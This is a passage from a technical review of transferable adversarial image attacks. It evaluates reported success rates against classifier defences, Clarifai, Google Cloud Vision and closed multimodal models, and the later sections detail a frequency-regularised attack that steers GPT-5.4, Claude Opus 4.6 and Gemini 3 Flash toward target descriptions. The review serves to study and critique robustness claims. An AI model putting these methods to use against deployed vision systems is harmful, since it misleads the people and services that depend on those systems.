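M3D, which trains its generator against two changing surrogates, reaches 80.2% against HGD, compared with an average of 61.9% against the seven ordinary victims. The other five attacks listed above OPS also do better against HGD than they do on average against the ordinary victims, so HGD gives little or no protection against them.

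HGD does stop weak attacks. Untargeted I-FGSM images fool it only 5.9% of the time, less often than they fool any ordinary victim model. The difference likely arises because a denoiser learns to remove the kinds of perturbation in its training set. Plain gradient noise may resemble those perturbations, while a generator's repeating patterns may look more like part of the picture.

### The OPS figures need checking

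OPS has a higher targeted success rate against each of the five defences (at least 36.3%) than on any of the seven ordinary victims (at most 34.3%). No other targeted attack in the benchmark shows this pattern. In the untargeted tests, OPS does worse against every defence than on VGG-16, as one would expect.

One possible explanation is that the defence figures for OPS count any wrong label as a success, as the benchmark's printed formula does, instead of only the target label. This would be consistent with the figures falling within the range of the benchmark's untargeted results. The random perturbations in OPS might also help it against defences that use noise, but that wouldn't explain why defended classifiers are easier to fool than undefended ones. Counting how many OPS images receive the target label would settle the question. Until someone does this, the figures are poor evidence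 that targeted attacks can beat these defences.

The results for SVRE, which uses several surrogates, show a smaller anomaly. It reaches 18.1% against NRP but only 9.2% on ResNet-50, which is apparently one of its own surrogates.

### LFAA against seven defences

Wang, Shi and Wang tested LFAA and C-GSP against a different set of defences, using generators trained on ResNet-50. Three of the defences alter the image before classifying it: random resizing and padding; NIPS-r3, an entry in the 2017 contest; and feature distillation, a form of JPEG compression designed to remove perturbations. The feature distillation figures below are calculated from the averages.

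| Defence | C-GSP | LFAA |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 with adversarial training | 15.9% | 24.2% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 with ensemble adversarial training | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| HGD | 62.0% | 68.6% |
| Random resizing and padding | 38.3% | 57.5% |
| NIPS-r3 | 37.1% | 57.1% |
| Feature distillation | about 16% | about 22% |
| NRP | 13.2% | 10.1% |
| Average | 29.4% | 36.8% |

Against defences, LFAA leads by an average of 7.4 points, about half its lead on undefended networks with the same surrogate. It does worse than C-GSP against NRP and the Inception-ResNet.

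Wang, Shi and Wang attribute LFAA's success to a perturbation that contains more information about the target and survives the defences. They don't test this explanation, and it doesn't account for the two cases where LFAA does worse. LFAA's perturbation might contain more fine detail than C-GSP's, which would make it easier for a purifier to remove. But LFAA should then also do worse than C-GSP against feature distillation, when in fact it does better.

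The results for adversarial training are far higher than the 0.1% to 0.2% in the benchmark. Both attacks did better on the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet than on the ordinary version. Ensemble adversarial training adds adversarial images made on several networks to the training data. This is probably a much weaker defence than searching for the worst perturbation against the network as it trains. Knowing that a classifier was "adversarially trained" is therefore not enough to judge how well it resists targeted attacks.

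### Why removing fine detail is not enough

JPEG compression and low-pass filters remove fine detail, but Yin and colleagues don't expect them to stop a determined attacker, because ordinary classifiers are sensitive to nearly all frequencies.

A filter also leaves an attacker many values to adjust. If a defence keeps only the central 45-by-45 square of waves, as in one of the networks that Yin and colleagues trained, a colour picture still has 6,075 adjustable values. The untargeted attack by Guo and colleagues always succeeded with 2,352, although it had full access to an undefended network.

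The defence also makes the network less accurate on foggy and low-contrast photographs. On ImageNet, the filtered network labelled 40.3% of foggy photographs correctly, compared with 57.2% for an ordinary network. With reduced contrast, the figures were 34.7% and 44.5%. Fog and low contrast mainly change the low frequencies, which the filtered network has to rely on.

### The trade-off with fog and contrast

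Training against random noise or adversarial attacks has a similar side effect. Yin and colleagues compared four networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with different kinds of damage, and averaged the results over five levels of severity. The AutoAugment training method applies a varied mixture of transformations to the training pictures.

| Test pictures | Ordinary | Trained with noise | Adversarially trained | AutoAugment |
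|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |

Training with noise raised accuracy on noisy pictures by about 25 points but lowered it by 18 points in fog and 25 points at low contrast. Adversarial training raised accuracy on noisy pictures by less and lowered it in fog by a similar amount. Yin and colleagues think both methods make a network ignore high frequencies and depend more on low ones. Their heat maps support this, and both networks were slightly more sensitive to the lowest frequencies than the ordinary network was.

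Training on low-frequency noise can make a network less accurate in fog, so frequency isn't the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues trained on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog, and accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because photographs have most of their content at low frequencies. Real fog also differs from random noise in ways that an average spectrum doesn't capture.

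AutoAugment shows that the trade-off isn't inevitable. It improved accuracy for 14 of the 15 kinds of damage, even after Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes to keep the comparison fair. But these tests measure resistance to fog, noise and similar damage, so they don't show that AutoAugment protects a classifier from an attacker.

### Transfer to transformers

The benchmark uses ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as its default surrogate, so its results on transformers measure how well attacks transfer to a different kind of network. Swin is more like a convolutional network than ViT is, because it computes attention within small windows.

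| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 22.8% | 2.4% | 10.5% |
| TTP | 71.8% | 8.0% | 30.5% |
| Clean feature mixup | 54.2% | 21.6% | 46.0% |
| Everywhere | 64.2% | 23.0% | 54.7% |
| M3D | 89.2% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| L2T | 80.5% | 41.5% | 84.3% |

Of the seven ordinary victims, ViT is the one that all six attacks fool least often. L2T reaches a 93.6% success rate on Visformer, which combines convolutional layers with attention. Attacks from a convolutional surrogate may therefore transfer better to transformers that share more of its design, but the victims probably also differ in how they were trained, so design may not be the only reason.

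On Swin, L2T's success rates are similar for untargeted attacks (86.4%) and targeted ones (84.3%). On ViT, they are 63.2% for untargeted attacks and 41.5% for targeted ones. The targeted attacks had far more steps, though, so similar success rates don't mean that the two kinds of attack are equally hard.

The benchmark doesn't test whether frequency explains these differences. We can't conclude that transformers ignore fine detail just because attention computes weighted averages over patches. This averaging might smooth out quick changes from one patch to the next, but a patch is often 16 pixels wide, and averaging between patches doesn't by itself remove the fine stripes within each one. Krishnamachari and colleagues also found that frequency sensitivity varies with architecture, dataset and training method, so it is risky to assume that all transformers have the same frequency bias.

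### Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision

Commercial systems are a harder test, because the attacker usually knows neither the model nor its training data. In 2016, Liu and colleagues attacked Clarifai, an image classification service, with images made using several ImageNet networks at once. They report that both untargeted and targeted images transferred, although they didn't query Clarifai to build a surrogate and Clarifai's labels were very different from ImageNet's.

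When the surrogate and victim use different labels, someone has to judge whether the victim's output is close enough to the target to count as a success. A service might return a broader term, a related object or several labels at once. Success rates therefore depend on this judgement, which isn't needed when both models share the same 1,000 labels.

Wang, Shi and Wang tested LFAA on Google Cloud Vision, which returns up to ten labels with scores of at least 50%. They used a generator trained on DenseNet-121 with 100 target labels. In the one case they illustrate, the target was "rock snake" and the service returned "snake". They count this as a success, but ImageNet has 17 kinds of snake, and an image that resembled any of them could have produced the same answer. They give no success rate, so the example shows only that such a transfer can happen.

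### Closed multimodal models

Multimodal language models accept pictures and answer in text, so an attacker has no fixed list of labels to choose a target from. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, paired 1,000 photographs from the 2017 contest with random target photographs. They altered each original so that a model would describe it much as it would describe the target. The surrogates were three versions of CLIP, all vision transformers, and the budget was 16.

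To measure success, they had the victim describe both the altered picture and the target photograph. Another model, GPT-4o, then rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. Its instructions assign scores of 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions that share a subject but differ in perspective or leave out details. The result depends heavily on this threshold:

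| Victim | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |

These rates aren't comparable with targeted success rates on ImageNet. A description that mentions a dog on a beach can score well whatever the breed, while an ImageNet classifier has to pick the right breed from more than a hundred. But the target is a whole scene, and the victim model may have to describe several things in it correctly to get a very high score.

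Accidental matches don't explain the results for these three models, because four older attacks never scored above 0.5 on any of them in tests with 100 pairs. The same attacks succeeded 9% to 16% of the time on Gemma 3, an open model, so some of the new attack's 28.0% success rate there may be accidental.

Yuan and colleagues also tested versions of the three closed models that reason before they answer. The attack's success rates changed by less than three percentage points. The researchers suggest that the attack corrupts the model's processing of the image before reasoning begins, so the reasoning doesn't correct the error.

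### How much frequency contributes there

The new attack weakens the high frequencies of the surrogate's gradient and matches what Yuan and colleagues call the high-frequency part of the surrogate's patch responses. "High-frequency" in the latter case refers to how quickly the responses change from one patch to the next, which has little to do with fine stripes in the picture.

Removing the gradient filter lowered success from 44.5% to 39.0% on GPT-5.4 and from 76.8% to 72.7% on Claude Opus 4.6, but raised it from 50.8% to 53.1% on Gemini 3 Flash. In a test on six victims, a moderate filter raised average success from 62.8% to 69.0%, while a weaker one lowered it to 60.5% and the strongest to 53.5%. Yuan and colleagues chose the filter's strength using some of the victims on which they report their main results, so an attacker without access to the victim might gain less from the filter.

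The number of surrogates made a much larger difference. With one CLIP model instead of three, the complete attack succeeded only 6% of the time on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude and 14% on Gemini.

Yuan and colleagues argue that the gradient filter also helps the attack survive defences that remove fine detail. They tested three simple changes to the finished pictures on 100 pairs. The first row below comes from another test, apparently on the same 100 pairs.

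| Change to the altered picture | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 82% | 55% |
| JPEG compression | 48% | 80% | 55% |
| Cropping the edges | 59% | 83% | 63% |
| Light Gaussian blur | 3% | 29% | 22% |

JPEG compression made almost no difference, which fits the paper's argument, but a light blur stopped most of the attacks. The blur is so weak that stripes repeating every 8 pixels keep about 94% of their contrast, and those repeating every 4 pixels keep about 79%. The attack must therefore still depend on very fine detail, probably because it takes the sign of the filtered gradient, which puts some high frequencies back.

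The low success rates after blurring were measured on pictures that weren't designed to withstand blur. An attacker who expected blurring could optimise the picture to work after it, but Yuan and colleagues didn't test this.
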